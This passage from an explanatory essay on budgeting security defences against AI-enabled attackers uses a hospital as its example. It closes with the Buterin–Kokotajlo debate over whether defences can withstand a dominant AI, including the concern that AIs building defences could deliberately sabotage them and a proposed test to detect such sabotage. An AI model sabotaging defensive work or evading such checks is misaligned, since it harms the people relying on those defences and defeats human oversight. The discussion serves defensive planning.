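The fourth step guards against the possibility that strengthening one defence makes a successful attack more likely. In the original example, with both ordinary routes hardened and the exploit still costing 25, suppose the hospital strengthens its login further, cutting the attacker's chance of success by that route from 0.1 to 0.05. The expected profit from credentials falls from 9 to 4, so the exploit, at 5, becomes the best route, and the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Few real attackers would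 notice such a small difference in profit, but it is still worth asking where the attacker would go next before adding to a defence that is already strong.

No data exist for calculating the reserve in the fifth step, but people can calculate a break-even figure and debate whether a particular measure would exceed it. In the earlier dosing example, another $100,000 of password work saved the hospital $50,000 a year. Spending the $100,000 on preventing the $2 billion disaster instead would be better if it cut the yearly chance of that disaster by more than one in 40,000. The reserve should be larger at a laboratory that could start an epidemic than at a shop whose worst loss is a week's sales.

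The reserve should fund exercises such as restoring systems from backups, practising a shutdown, and paying people to attack the institution with current AI agents, rather than preparation for one imagined plot. Joyce recommends paying for such attacks, arguing that somebody will test the network anyway and the owner may as well get the results.

For the sixth step, the hospital should recalculate when a new model makes one of the switching points plausible, when a capable model becomes free to download, or when the hospital gives an AI agent new permissions. These events are a better guide to timing than a fixed schedule.

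### Measures that help on every route

Least privilege does well in the table because it works whichever route the attacker takes. Its advantage grows if the hospital's list of routes is incomplete. If there were an unlisted route with a 40 per cent chance of success and a cost of 5, an attacker facing the three single-route measures would take it. Against the login check and least privilege, the same route would succeed only 16 per cent of the time, even though that combination costs $20,000 less than the three single-route measures.

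The 60 per cent reduction is invented, and a real institution should measure its own reduction by having testers start from an ordinary employee's account. Joyce did recommend measures of this general kind in 2016, saying that "well-run networks really do make our job hard". According to Good Morning America, his advice included limiting access to data, dividing networks into segments and having an administrator who pays attention to unusual activity.

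General measures also have drawbacks. Least privilege annoys staff, who may ask for exceptions until few restrictions remain. A monitoring system that covers every route is a single point of failure if the attacker gets its credentials, as OpenAI's agents did. Such systems also usually cover only routes through the computer network, so a hospital with excellent network segmentation can still hire an impostor or buy contaminated drugs.

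A measure that blocks only one route is worth funding when the route costs little to close, as with the login check, or when one successful use of the route would be disastrous, as with DNA orders.

Displacement also happens between institutions. If one hospital closes a route, the attacker may move to the hospital in the next town, so some of the first hospital's gain comes from shifting harm to the second. Böhme and Moore describe criminals with networks of hijacked computers who concentrate on the most careless internet providers and leave when a provider cleans up. Fixing a flaw in software that both hospitals use protects them both, which is a good reason for governments to help pay for such fixes.

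### Signs that the budget is wrong

One of the clearest signs that an institution gives novel routes too much weight is that testers keep finding the same ordinary weakness. If they report the same shared password two years in a row while the institution buys a system to detect unknown AI weapons, it is misspending its budget. Another sign is that nobody can say which step of a feared scenario needs the new capability, or whether an ordinary defence would stop the step before it.

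In an institution that gives ordinary routes too much weight, phishing and password theft may fall every year while total losses don't, because attackers have moved to other routes, as British card criminals did. Other signs are intrusions into machines that had every available update, cost estimates that predate the current generation of AI models, and a plan that assumes the institution is too small to interest anyone. Joyce adds the omission of old equipment. Many institutions leave unsupported machines out of their plans because nothing can be done about them, but Joyce expects capable attackers to scan those machines first.

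To interpret a fall in incident numbers, a threat modeller therefore needs to know whether attackers gave up, moved to another route, or became better at hiding.

### Can hardening keep pace with AI?

Any of these budgets could fail if attackers improve faster than the institution can repair its weaknesses. For software flaws, the average number open at any time is roughly:

open flaws = flaws found per month × months needed to fix each one

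If people find ten flaws a month in a hospital's software and each takes two months to fix, about 20 are open at any time. If AI triples the number found and halves the repair time, the backlog grows to about 30 despite the faster repairs. Defenders can catch up if repairs speed up as much as discovery, or if the software starts to run out of flaws.

Some evidence supports the optimistic view that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Microsoft fixed a then-record 570 flaws in one month of 2026 and about 620 the next, which Schneier on Security describes as a good example of this. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that faster discovery could leave government hackers with fewer secret flaws to use. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released a tool that can temporarily block an attack while an organisation tests the permanent fix (Geller, 2026,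 *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation*).

But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework designed to take advantage of this. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three experienced security leaders said AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Joyce objected to the optimists that "we suck at patching", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Large technology companies may cope, but much equipment has no supplier or nobody available to install the fix.

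Both sides could be right at different times. Joshua Wright of the SANS Institute thinks that software may be safer in three to seven years and that the hard part is surviving until then. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* says the outcome depends on whether AI can also speed up writing and testing fixes. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that neither attackers nor defenders are bound to gain more from AI, because decisions about research and deployment will affect the balance.

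Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, extends the optimistic case to catastrophes in *My response to AI 2027*. He accepts the scenario's very rapid progress but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and disease sensors in buildings. Developers with equally good AI could find the flaws in critical software before releasing it, and everyone could have an AI on their own device that warns them about manipulation.

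Buterin's argument about disease is the most specific. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would stop measles spreading. A tenfold reduction, his more cautious estimate, would not, since each case would still infect between 1.2 and 1.8 people. Even partial protection could matter, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could fail.

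Buterin says all this requires that the AI does not control everyone's physical security, cannot disable all defences at once by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that these conditions would hold. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he replies that in the scenario nobody has learned to make a highly capable AI loyal by the time people need one to protect them. He adds that even loyal AIs might lose if they were six months behind. Protecting France's power grid from hackers, for example, would not protect France from a much larger robot army. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski points out that AIs would build the defences and could deliberately build them badly. Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences early enough, and asks why nobody had made an AI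 to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, defends part of Buterin's case there. He argues that an attacker would also need years to roll out physical infrastructure, so a six-month lead may not be decisive. To test for sabotage, he suggests asking the AI for its 50 best defensive ideas, asking human experts for theirs, and investigating if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo replies that people would argue about what the missing ideas meant instead of acting on them.

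Kokotajlo believes that with advanced AI, attack generally beats defence, and wants countries to regulate its development together. Buterin also wants superintelligent AI to arrive later, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, so they disagree mainly about how much hardening can improve safety if development doesn't slow. Buterin's case is convincing if several AIs compete and some are trustworthy, but weak if one AI or a group of cooperating AIs has a large lead.

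A hospital can't slow AI development, so it should harden its systems whichever view is right. Governments can do both, and slowing development would help most where repairs depend on physical work. For example, an AI may find a flaw in an old hospital scanner within an hour, but the hospital could need years to raise the money for a new one.
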